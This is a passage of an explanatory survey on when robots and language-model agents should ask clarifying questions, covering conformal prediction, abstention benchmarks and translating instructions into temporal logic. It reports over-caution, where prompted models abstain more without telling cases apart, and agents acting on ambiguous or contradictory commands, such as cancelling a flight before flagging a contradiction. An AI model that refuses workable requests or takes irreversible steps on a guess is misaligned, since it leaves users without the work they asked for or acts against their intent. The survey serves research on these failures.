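The robot has a clear reason to ask when synthesis fails, but most misreadings don't make it fail. To catch those, the robot has to estimate how likely its reading is to be wrong and decide whether a question is worth interrupting the user.

### When does a question pay?

Let p be the probability that the robot's likeliest reading is right, and L the cost of acting on a wrong one. A question costs c, because it takes the user's time. With probability e the answer is wrong, perhaps because the user misheard the question. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while asking and then following the answer costs c + eL. Asking therefore pays when

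(1 − p − e)L > c

As an illustration with invented numbers, let p = 0.9, L = 50 and c = 2:

| Chance of a wrong answer (e) | (1 − p − e)L | Cost of the question | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.08 | 1 | 2 | Act |

The break-even error rate for users' answers is e = 0.06. If the loss from a mistake, L, were 500 instead of 50, the question would be worth asking even at e = 0.08. But if users' answers are wrong more often than the robot's guess, no value of L makes it worth asking and obeying the answer. This could easily happen when the user has to check a formula, which people often do badly.

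The rule leaves out some options. In the charging-point example, the robot can keep off the wet floor whichever reading is right, so it takes a detour but doesn't need to ask. A robot could also weigh the user's answer against its own estimate instead of simply obeying it.

The main difficulty is estimating p. A language model can give a confidence for each reading, but readings it scores at 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten. The scores that Fushimi and colleagues attach to parse trees have the same problem.

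### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even if the model's confidences are badly off. Suppose the robot's designers accept missing the correct reading in 10 percent of cases, and have 19 example instructions with known answers to calibrate the method.

1. Someone marks the correct reading of each of the 19 instructions.
2. The model gives its confidence in each correct reading. The score is 1 minus that confidence, so a high score means that the model found the correct reading unlikely.
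3. The program sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as the threshold, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.
4. For a new instruction, the program keeps every reading whose score is no higher than the threshold.
5. If one reading remains, the robot acts on it. If more than one remains, the robot asks.

Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.70. The robot then keeps every reading with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model gives the two readings of "reach B or reach C while avoiding A" confidences of 0.68 and 0.32, the robot keeps both and asks the user. If the confidences were 0.85 and 0.15, it would keep only the first reading and act on it.

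The 10 percent comes from ranking the scores. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its correct reading is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, a chance of 2 in 20.

This argument holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. If a model often gives the correct reading low confidence, the threshold loosens, so more readings pass and the robot asks more questions. A poor model therefore takes more of the user's time, but the error rate stays at the target.

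A 1 percent error target needs at least 99 examples. The 10 percent error rate is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the designers might have collected, but they collect only one. About one set in twelve would produce a threshold that keeps the correct reading less than 80 percent of the time.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to robot planning with language models, in a system called KnowNo. In one task, the user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends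 too much on its length.

They calibrated the system on 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They also made the threshold stricter so that the target would hold for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler method, which adds options in order of raw confidence until their combined confidence reaches a preset level. They tuned the simpler method to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo in simulation.

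| Robot and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Arm sorting toy food, 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the plan, with fewer questions than the simpler method. It still asked often, partly because many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. In the sorting task, it asked at least once in 92 percent of trials. The kitchen robot also completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and has a correct list of the objects in front of it.

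KnowNo was also tested with a different language model, GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. It still chose the right plan 87 percent of the time, but it had to ask in 86 percent of cases. All these models are now old, and with a current one KnowNo would probably ask less often.

KnowNo's target is also the same for every task. Under the rule above, a robot should ask more readily before heating a metal bowl than before choosing between two brands of soda, because a mistake with the bowl is much worse. Designers could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but each group of tasks would then need its own calibration examples.

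### Asking about one piece of a formula

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind KnowNo, which chooses between actions, to translation into LTL. It builds the formula one piece at a time, and each piece is an operator or a condition such as "the robot has picked up the red box".

At each step, the system sends the same prompt to a language model several times and uses each answer's frequency as the confidence in that answer. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", suppose the formula so far is "F(" and the system prompts the model five times for the next piece. Two answers are the red box, one is the red package, one is a green bottle and one is malformed. The system discards the malformed answer and counts "red package" as another name for the red box, which gives the red box a confidence of 0.75 and the green bottle 0.25.

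If only the red box passes the threshold, the system adds it and continues. If both pass, it asks a second model the same question and keeps only the pieces that pass for both models. It asks the user only if more than one piece remains. If the right piece is missing from the list, the user can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

One wrong piece can make a whole formula wrong, so each calibration sentence's score is the lowest confidence that either model gave to a correct piece. KnowNo scores tasks with several steps in a similar way.

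The main tests used sentences about delivery and transport, with GPT-4o as the first model and DeepSeek v3 as the second. For each target, the researchers ran ten rounds, each with 200 sentences for calibration and 20 for testing.

| Target | Correct, one model | Formulas needing the user, one model | Correct, two models | Formulas needing the user, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.33% | 30% | 94.44% | 0% |
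| 97% | 97% | 36% | 96.77% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 36.5% | 99.24% | 4% |

A version that always took the first model's most frequent answer got 87.4 percent right on a separate sample of 182 sentences. Adding the second model kept accuracy close to the target and removed most of the questions to the user. At the 99 percent target, the share of formulas that needed the user's input fell from 36.5 to 4 percent. Each figure comes from only about 200 test sentences, so accuracy differences of about a point don't mean much.

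Many of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the first model wrote

F( monument_3 ∧ photo ) ∧ G monument_3

which requires the robot to be at the monument from the very start. The correct formula puts the "always" inside the brackets:

F( monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3 )

If the system is unsure at this point, the user may have to choose between a closing bracket and ∧. Few people who want a photograph of a monument could make that choice reliably unless the question were worded better.

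### When the instructions change

The ranking argument fails if new instructions differ from the calibration examples. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this by calibrating the system on delivery tasks and then giving it other tasks, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring a building.

| Target | Correct on the new tasks | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
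| 97% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 99 percent target, the error rate should have been at most 1 percent, but it was 15.5 percent. Yet the system asked the user about only 6 percent of formulas, compared with 4 percent on familiar tasks. In most failures, the correct piece was missing from the options of one or both models. A household robot could have the same problem when it gets a new attachment, or when a visitor phrases things differently from the family.

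Even on familiar instructions, the guarantee is only an average, so a robot can meet it and still often misread one kind of request. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests are routine errands, and the robot misreads 2 percent of them. The other 10 are safety rules, and it misreads 30 percent of those. It then makes 4.8 mistakes per 100 requests, which meets a 95 percent target.

### Correct according to whom?

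Calibration also needs someone to decide which formula is correct. In one of Sundarsingh and colleagues' examples, the robot must keep out of region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". They chose a formula that lets the robot finish the delivery before reaching street 4. They acknowledge another reading, in which the delivery comes after street 4, but count it as wrong. They note that accuracy may suffer if the person labeling the calibration sentences reads such instructions differently from the robot's user.

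The method measures how well the model predicts the labels, but a sentence can be ambiguous even when its label is easy to predict. If the people who label the examples always read "while avoiding A" narrowly, and the model does too, the narrow reading gets high confidence and the robot has no reason to ask. It can meet its target on those labels and still drive across a wet floor when the user meant the wide reading.

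Adding a second model doesn't fully solve this. If the first model leaves open whether the avoidance applies to the whole trip and the second accepts only the narrow reading, the system adopts the narrow reading without asking. In the delivery tests, almost all the questions skipped this way were unnecessary, according to the labels. But two models trained on similar text may well interpret requests in similar ways. If both assign high confidence to the same wrong reading, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

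*Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) found that debate with other models can make a good model less likely to ask. Three small language models debated whether requests such as "put a few red blocks on the bowl" were ambiguous. One model proposed a verdict or a question, and the other two agreed or objected, for up to five rounds. When Gemma, the best model, led the debate, the success rate fell from 80 percent alone to 48.3 percent. When the weaker Mistral led, it rose from 28.3 to 76.7 percent. All the tested requests were ambiguous, so the study doesn't measure how many needless questions the debates would produce.

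The last assumption is that the user chooses correctly. KnowNo's guarantee requires faithful help, and Sundarsingh and colleagues assume a "benign user" who picks the right piece whenever it is on the list. Both therefore set the user's error rate, e, to zero. Suppose the robot targets 99 percent accuracy and asks about 36.5 percent of formulas. If users got 8 percent of those wrong, their mistakes alone would add about 3 percentage points of error. With two models and questions on 4 percent of formulas, they would add only about 0.3 points. Asking less often also reduces the error that users introduce, provided the questions the robot drops were unnecessary.

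### Asking about the right things

A useful test includes instructions that call for a question and similar ones that don't. Otherwise, a robot could get a perfect score by questioning everything. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 such pairs for a kitchen robot. For example, "pour it into a ceramic mug" is clear, but "pour it into a mug" is not when there is also a glass mug. They sorted the ambiguous tasks by what the robot would need to resolve them:

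- Preferences, such as which mug the user wants. The robot should ask.
- Common sense, such as using a toaster to toast bread. The robot should manage alone.
- Safety, such as picking a plate that can go in the microwave. Again, the robot should normally know.

The researchers tried KnowNo and several other methods with four language models. The table shows how often the robot asked under some of these combinations. LofreeCP, another conformal method, relies partly on how often the model repeats an answer.

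| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

None of these combinations led the robot to ask more often about preferences than about clear tasks. Whether it asked had almost nothing to do with whether the instruction was ambiguous, even where an overall help rate of 20 or 50 percent might look reasonable.

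The models are old, and the results may reflect this particular set-up as much as conformal prediction. The researchers aimed for 80 percent success, but KnowNo's options contained at most 36 percent of the keywords that marked the user's intention, even on clear tasks. The two measures differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the models often failed to propose the right action at all. When the researchers reran KnowNo on its original, simpler tasks, it succeeded 79 percent of the time. Those scenes had three or four objects, while the new kitchens had about 23 on average.

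The rule that a robot shouldn't ask about safety is also debatable. A competent robot should know which plate is safe to microwave, but if it is only 95 percent sure and a mistake could start a fire, it should ask under the cost rule. Ivanova and colleagues accept that obvious questions are less annoying when they concern safety, but they still score these questions as errors.

### Knowing when not to answer

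Two newer tests measure abstention, which means holding back from answering or acting when the robot lacks what it needs. Asking for clarification counts as abstaining. In the first, *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch videos of indoor scenes and then write 500 questions for a household robot. Of these, 32.4 percent lacked information the robot would need. The researchers then built a test of 1,636 unanswerable and 1,636 answerable questions.

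The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.79 percent of the unanswerable questions, while people did so on 91.17 percent. The gap was widest for unclear references, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets. Gemini abstained on 4.4 percent of these and people on 88.55 percent. In a navigation test, unanswerable questions lowered the share of trips that reached the target from 77 to 61 percent. The robot also took longer, processing 51 camera frames on average instead of 36.

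In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models on commands instead of questions. They generated 6,069 instructions for photographs of real scenes, none of which the robot should simply carry out. Some named a missing object, some were physically impossible, and others could refer equally well to several objects. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 percent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5 percent.

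Across the six models, the abstention rate was 41.3 percent when the object was missing but only 2.6 percent when several objects fitted the instruction. GPT-5.4's most common failure was to pick one of the possible objects and carry on. If someone says "put that one in the sink" near two cups, a robot using such a model will probably take one of them without asking.

Instructing the robot model to abstain when necessary, and giving it a few examples, raised its abstention rate from 18.2 to 93.6 percent on a subset of 1,000 tasks. But every task called for abstention, so a robot that refused all requests would have scored 100 percent.

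Wu and colleagues' paired questions suggest that over-caution is a risk. When they gave a similar instruction to a small model, it abstained on 75.9 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6 percent. But the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9 to 56.8 percent, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. The model became more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Training on examples seemed to work better, but the scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. The model had learned which wordings usually went with unanswerable questions and wasn't using the images to check details such as the number of white cabinets in the room.

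### Do newer models ask more often when they should?

Newer models aren't consistently better at abstaining. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 abstained on 22 percent of the unanswerable questions and the older GPT-4o on 32 percent. Yeke and colleagues found that giving GPT-5.4 models more time to reason made them abstain less, perhaps because they used the extra time to find a plausible way to proceed.

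The most informative comparison covers software agents, which carry out tasks with computer tools. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. A model got a pair right only if it completed one task and held back on the other. GPT-4o got 33.0 percent of pairs right, GPT-5 49.6, GPT-5.1 40.6 and GPT-5.5 52.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5 percent. The paper reports that the Claude and Gemini families became better at holding back, by 13 and 22 points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back. These trends are hard to interpret, because Gemini's 22-point gain comes from comparing a small, fast model with a larger one.

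Some agents recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. A robot would make the same mistake if it poured the coffee into the glass mug and then asked which mug the user wanted.

More recent models sometimes ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements out, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8 percent of the time, and no other model exceeded 5 percent. But of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. About 9 percent of the answers conflicted with the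 task, and agents that received such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that software agents with an incomplete or ambiguous goal would succeed about 15 percentage points more often if they received the information they asked for. For robots, there is less evidence from current models. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models still overestimate how well they can interpret vague commands when they aren't told to ask.

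Training can improve decisions about whether to ask. With the method in *CLEAT* (2026), an agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague text instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95 percent of cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they decided correctly.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they prompted but did not train either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method therefore uses two rewards. One depends on whether the model was right to ask, and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A model that asks "Could you clarify?" about an ambiguous request earns the first reward, but little of the second if the user just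 repeats the request.

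## What should the robot ask, and how should it use the answer?

Once a robot has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. For "slow down when you come near me", it could ask any of these:

| Type | Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing value | "How close is 'near'?" | Mistakes in the rest of the formula |
| Choose between readings | "Should I slow down whenever I'm close to you, or only when I'm coming towards you?" | A reading that isn't on the list |
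| Confirm a paraphrase | "Within 1.5 m of you, I'll move at 0.3 m/s or less. Is that right?" | A mistake that the user doesn't notice |
| Correct one fragment | "I took 'near me' to mean closer than 1.5 m. Do you want to change that?" | The way the fragments fit together |

Asking the user for a value or a choice of readings clarifies the request but doesn't check the formula, so the translator can still get a clear request wrong. A paraphrase or a fragment shows the user part of what the translator produced.

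The robot also has to use the answer correctly. If the user says "two metres", a program can put the number straight into the formula. If the user says "only when you're coming towards me", the structure of the formula has to change, and a language model that translates the sentence again may introduce a new mistake.

### Correcting one piece of the formula

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that lets users correct fragments of a translation. A language model translates a sentence into LTL and pairs phrases from the sentence with pieces of the formula. The system runs the model several times, shows the most common pairs and offers the alternatives in a menu. The user can edit, add or delete pairs, and the model then produces a new formula from the sentence and the revised pairs.

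For example, the model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to hold at every moment. If a means that someone is in the hall and b means that the robot moves slowly, this formula requires someone to be in the hall all the time. Changing the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b" produced the right formula, G(a → b).

Five experts wrote 36 test sentences that they thought would be difficult, at least nine of which were ambiguous. Andresel and colleagues later reused these sentences. Codex, an OpenAI model, translated 44.4 percent of them correctly before any editing, and 86.1 percent were correct after at most three rounds of edits. Current models make fewer mistakes to begin with, so both figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers made the edits themselves and could compare the results with the experts' formulas, so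 the test shows that the errors were easy to repair but doesn't show whether an ordinary user would find them.

The edits require some knowledge of logic. In "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the model translated "in the next two steps" as exactly two steps later. The expert meant now or one step later, so the correction was b ∨ X b, where X means "at the next step". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tries to help people without this training by having models briefly explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses.

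Small fragments can also hide an ambiguity of scope. In "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the phrase "while avoiding A" could apply only to reaching C or to both options. Both readings contain the same pieces, F B, F C and G ¬A, so a user could approve all three and still get the wrong formula. The system would have to show a larger piece, such as everything that "while avoiding A" applies to.

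### From nine formulas to one

A robot can also generate many formulas and use the user's answers to eliminate most of them. The DialogueSTL system does this in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022). In the paper's main example, a simulated robot in a grid world is told to "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube".

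1. The program splits the sentence at "and". It matches the two tasks to the conditions lamp_on and cube_held, and "and" to ∧. It also adds F to the list of operators, because tasks often need an "eventually".
2. It combines these parts into nine candidate formulas.
3. It asks whether the tasks should happen in sequence. A yes removes six candidates, including F lamp_on ∧ F cube_held, which allows either order.
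4. It asks for details that the sentence leaves out, such as the time limits and which cube to pick up.
5. It compares the remaining three formulas with a demonstration by the user. The right formula must accept the whole demonstration but reject any unfinished part of it, on the assumption that people don't do more than the task needs.

Without their time limits, the three remaining formulas are:

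- lamp_on ∧ cube_held
- lamp_on ∧ F cube_held
- F( lamp_on ∧ F cube_held )

Only the last of these allows the lamp to be off at the start, so a demonstration that begins in the dark eliminates the other two. The robot could probably have eliminated them without a demonstration, by checking whether the lamp was on. The final formula is

F[0,15]( lamp_on ∧ F[0,10] cube_held )

or "turn on the lamp within 15 seconds, and be holding the purple cube within 10 seconds of that."

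However, this formula doesn't enforce the order that the user asked for. Suppose the robot picks up the cube at second 5 and is still holding it when it turns the lamp on at second 9. The formula is satisfied at second 9, even though the cube came first. The program used the answer to remove a formula that allowed either order, but kept another that does the same. Adding ¬cube_held U lamp_on would fix this. The program could have found the problem by testing the final formula on a run in which the robot picked up the cube first.

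Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested the system on paraphrases of ten instructions. It asked one to three questions on average and found the exact formula in 71 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the instruction. A simple program answered all the questions using the correct formula, so the failures came from other steps, such as splitting the sentence. Wrong answers from real users would cause more failures.

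A blank in a formula can also lead the system to ask an unnecessary question. After the instruction "Always don't hit into walls", the system asks how many seconds the constraint should hold, although the instruction already included the answer, "always". The simulated user answers 1,000, so the rule expires after less than 17 minutes.

### Clarifying the request before translating it

Fang and colleagues' system, ClarifySTL, asks its questions before it produces the final formula. It deals with vagueness first, because a sentence can still have several readings after the user supplies all the missing values.

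1. A language model trained for this purpose checks whether a time, number or condition is missing or imprecise.
2. If so, another model asks about it and rewrites the request to include the answer. The system repeats both steps until it finds nothing more to fill in.
3. A separate detector checks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "it" or a time limit with an unclear starting point.
4. If it finds any, a language model translates the request several times. The system turns each candidate formula back into English, a technique called back-translation. The model then compares these versions with the original request and asks about the point where they differ.
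5. The model rewrites the request again. When no ambiguity remains, the system translates it into STL.

Comparing the candidates in English works better than comparing them in logic. When GPT-4o wrote questions by comparing English back-translations of the formulas, human raters judged 94.6 percent of the questions correct, versus 67.1 percent when it compared the formulas directly. Using more than about three candidates added little benefit.

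Fang and colleagues compared ClarifySTL with KGST, the best earlier translator, and with general language models, on the DeepSTL and STL-DivEn datasets. The table shows the share of symbols that matched the reference formula:

| Method | DeepSTL | STL-DivEn |
|---|---|---|
| KGST, no questions | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| ClarifySTL | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no questions | 40.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with its own questions | 45.7% | 54.7% |

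ClarifySTL beats KGST by 14.31 and 13.50 percentage points on full formulas, and by 12.90 and 13.45 points when names and numbers are ignored. The paper's summary gives slightly different gains of 13.92 and 12.57 points for full formulas, and 12.08 and 12.99 points without names and numbers. When formulas were checked against sample behaviours, ClarifySTL also raised agreement with the reference formula from 70.3 to 82.7 percent on DeepSTL and from 73.6 to 84.9 percent on STL-DivEn.

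Asking questions did not always help. All five general models did better on DeepSTL when they asked, but worse on STL-DivEn. These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the result suggests that asking a badly chosen question can be worse than not asking, perhaps because the system rewrites a request that was already clear.

The paper reports an average accuracy of 90.9 percent at detecting vagueness and ambiguity, with detailed results ranging from 89.1 to 93.1 percent. Three computer science students with some training in STL scored 79 to 82 percent on vagueness and 72 to 73 percent on ambiguity. The detectors learned from clear requests that GPT-4o had rewritten to be vague or ambiguous, so they may be less accurate when people are unclear in conversation.

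According to the paper's summary, human raters also judged that ClarifySTL clarified 93.8 percent of the defective requests, and that 93.3 percent of its questions about vagueness and 94.3 percent of those about ambiguity were effective. But the raters had at least two years' experience of writing STL, and the ten people who answered the questions had at least three. Those ten were also clarifying requests from a dataset rather than something they wanted themselves. Even these specialists sometimes ended up with different formulas for the same request: three people clarified each defective one, and 87.2 percent of the pairs of resulting formulas matched.

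### A clarified request can still be mistranslated

Fang and colleagues illustrate ClarifySTL with a request about two signals, x₁ and x₂, which could be any measured quantities. If x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, then x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The system asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user says the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The clarified request is that x₂ will "decrease 0.5 for the next 30 seconds" from that moment. The system translates this as

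F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The formula starts checking x₂ at the wrong time. In STL, G[0,30] p, evaluated at time t, requires p to hold at every moment from t to t + 30. In this formula, the G is outside the F, so the program evaluates both at time 0. It checks x₂ from second 0 to second 30, no matter when x₁ crosses 0.2. If x₁ crosses at second 100, the formula should check x₂ from second 100 to second 130, but it doesn't check any of that period.

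The quantity is wrong too. A decrease of 0.5 is a change, while x₂ < 0.5 is a limit on the level. Suppose x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100:

| What x₂ does | Request | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.0 until the crossing, then drops to 1.5 for 30 seconds | Met | Violated |
| Stays at 0.4 until the crossing, then rises to 3.0 | Broken | Satisfied |

Moving the G inside the F's scope would not be enough, because STL, as the paper defines it, compares the signals' current values with fixed numbers. The formula would also need an extra signal that stores the value of x₂ at the crossing.

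The system's question contributed to the error in quantity, because "What specific value should signal x2 decrease?" doesn't distinguish a decrease *by* 0.5 from a decrease *to* 0.5. But even if the user had meant "to 0.5", the formula would still check the wrong 30 seconds. The clarified request states the starting point, so the timing error comes from the translation.

If x₁ showed that someone had entered the room and x₂ were the robot's speed, the robot could obey this formula by driving slowly for the first 30 seconds and then speeding up when a visitor arrived. ClarifySTL uses back-translation to look for ambiguity in the request, but in this example it doesn't read the final formula back to the user. A faithful back-translation of the formula would be "If x₁ exceeds 0.2 at any time between seconds 10 and 150, x₂ must stay below 0.5 from second 0 to second 30." A user who read it carefully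 could spot both mistakes.

### Reading the formula back

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, build their system around this check. The system translates a request into STL, turns the formula back into English and shows the user only the English. The user can accept it or explain what is wrong, in which case the system tries again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the user says "The projector blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small language model produces F[0,300] blind_closed, and the back-translation is "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replies that the blind has to stay closed throughout, and the model changes F to G.

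Turning a formula into English is easier than the reverse because the formula already contains every number, time limit and connection. The system must work from the formula alone, because if it also sees the original request, it may repeat the user's words and hide a mistake in the formula. Even an accurate back-translation can be ambiguous. "Reach B or reach C while avoiding A" describes both the narrow formula, where avoiding A applies only to C, and the wide one, where it applies to both B and C. The robot could show the user what the narrow formula allows by saying, "If I go to B, I may drive through A."

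On 500 requests, with a language model playing the user, the two strongest translators improved from about 89 percent to 99.2 percent, with about 0.2 corrections per request. Most of the gain came from the content of the corrections. The strongest model reached 99.5 percent when the simulated user explained the mistake, but only 89.9 percent when the user just said the formula was wrong and asked it to try again.

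Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, who tried 40 requests with each of seven models. Users accepted a formula in 72.1 percent of sessions and gave 730 corrections. Most of the failures came from the weakest models. With the four strongest, users accepted 92.5 to 100 percent of formulas and made 0.3 to 1.2 corrections per request. A weak model may not be able to use a correction. In another example, a small model had to combine four constraints on a food-delivery robot. It repaired one constraint by round 4, then returned the same incomplete formula until the rounds ran out, although the user kept pointing out what was missing.

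Experts found mistakes in only five of the 634 formulas that had been through the full process. But real users accepted just 202 formulas in the study, so the language model must have approved most of the 634. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how well people notice mistakes in a back-translation.

An automated check is not always a reliable substitute for asking the user. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used one model to translate formulas back into natural language and another to compare the result with the original instruction. Given one correct and one incorrect STL translation, this check rated the incorrect one as more suspicious 63.4 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The rate was 87.1 percent with a logic for spatial tasks and a different translator. Part of the difficulty is that 114 instructions in the data appeared with conflicting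 reference formulas. The checking program also lacks the user's knowledge of what they meant.

The same study points to a weakness in looking for ambiguity by translating a request several times, as ClarifySTL does. When the translator gave the same STL formula every time, that formula was still wrong in 37.5 percent of cases. The back-translations don't differ in those cases, so the system finds nothing to ask about.

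### Asking the most useful question

When several preferences would explain what a user has done, the robot can look for the question that best separates them. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The user gives two demonstrations. A language model then proposes preferences that fit both, such as "fruit goes on the top shelf" or "fruit stays together on any shelf", until there are five candidates. The system writes 20 yes-or-no questions and estimates how someone with each preference would answer.

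Suppose the five candidates are equally likely. If the answer to a question would be yes under two of them and no under the other three, an accurate answer leaves 2.6 candidates on average (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3). A question that singles out one candidate leaves 3.4 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4). The system picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, updates the probabilities after the answer, and repeats.

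The robot stops asking when it has a plan that is good enough under all the likely preferences. If those preferences differ only about milk and there is no milk to put away, it can start without asking. This saves the user's time, though the robot may have to ask when someone next buys milk.

In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found the right preference 58 percent of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that decided for itself what to ask and when to stop asked more than three times as many questions and was right 39 percent of the time, only slightly better than a model that asked nothing (35 percent). The models are from 2024, and a language model played the user, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

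In 19 percent of APRICOT's failures, the language models and the test data put the same food in different categories, such as when the data treated tomatoes as vegetables and the model treated them as fruit. A real user could answer a question about vegetables truthfully and still find the tomatoes on the wrong shelf. Asking "Where do tomatoes go?" would avoid this, but the answer would cover only tomatoes.

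### Leading questions and missing options

The wording of a question can favour one answer. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the system could ask whether "turn on the lamp and then pick up the cube" is acceptable, instead of asking whether the two tasks should happen in sequence. If the user says yes, the system concludes that the lamp has to come first. But a user who doesn't care about the order would also say yes. A better question is "Does the lamp have to be on first, or can I do them in either order?"

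Questions about values can also be leading. If someone says "that scared me" and the robot asks "How much slower should I go?", it assumes that speed was the problem. The user will probably give a number, even if they wanted a warning. Asking "What scared you?" first leaves other explanations open, but the answer is harder to interpret.

A list of options has a similar effect if the right one is missing, as it was in 26.2 percent of APRICOT's failures. Suppose only two candidates remain, both wrong and each with a probability of 0.5. The user truthfully gives an answer that is nine times as likely under the first as under the second. The robot raises its probability for the first to 0.9 and may stop asking, even though the user doesn't have that preference.

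A "none of these" option, like option E in KnowNo, lets the user reject the whole list. If the user chooses it, the robot needs to ask for the preference in the user's own words, because more questions about the same list won't help. This only works if users notice that their meaning is missing, which is difficult when one option is almost right.

### How many questions are too many?

Every extra question is another chance for a wrong answer. If users get 8 percent of answers wrong, the chance that all their answers are right is 85 percent for two questions but only 51 percent for eight. In Wang, Chin and colleagues' fridge tests, asking too many questions lowered accuracy for the more complex preferences, mainly because the models made mistakes when they answered or interpreted the questions. The effect might be stronger with people because, unlike the simulated user, they can get tired,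 as one of Shankar and colleagues' participants did.

ClarifySTL needed 3.7 rounds per request on average. At that rate, setting up twenty household rules would take 74 rounds. With Ye and Yin's strongest model, a user setting up the same twenty rules would make about seven corrections and read about 27 back-translations, one for each rule and one for each correction. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems handled different requests. Still, it suggests that a household robot with a good translator should often make a first attempt and read it back, and save its other questions for details it would have to guess.

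Better questions also reduce the number of clarification rounds. When Fang and colleagues replaced either of ClarifySTL's specialised question generators with a general prompt, the average rose from 3.7 rounds to at least 6, and the final formulas were less accurate.

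## Can people tell when a constraint does not say what they meant?

A robot that reads a constraint back in English relies on its user to notice when the constraint is wrong. Ye and Yin, whose system works this way, acknowledge that a user's approval doesn't prove that the formula matches the intention. Experiments with people who check formal specifications suggest that approval can be weak evidence. Participants often accepted wrong specifications and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

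### Capture the flag

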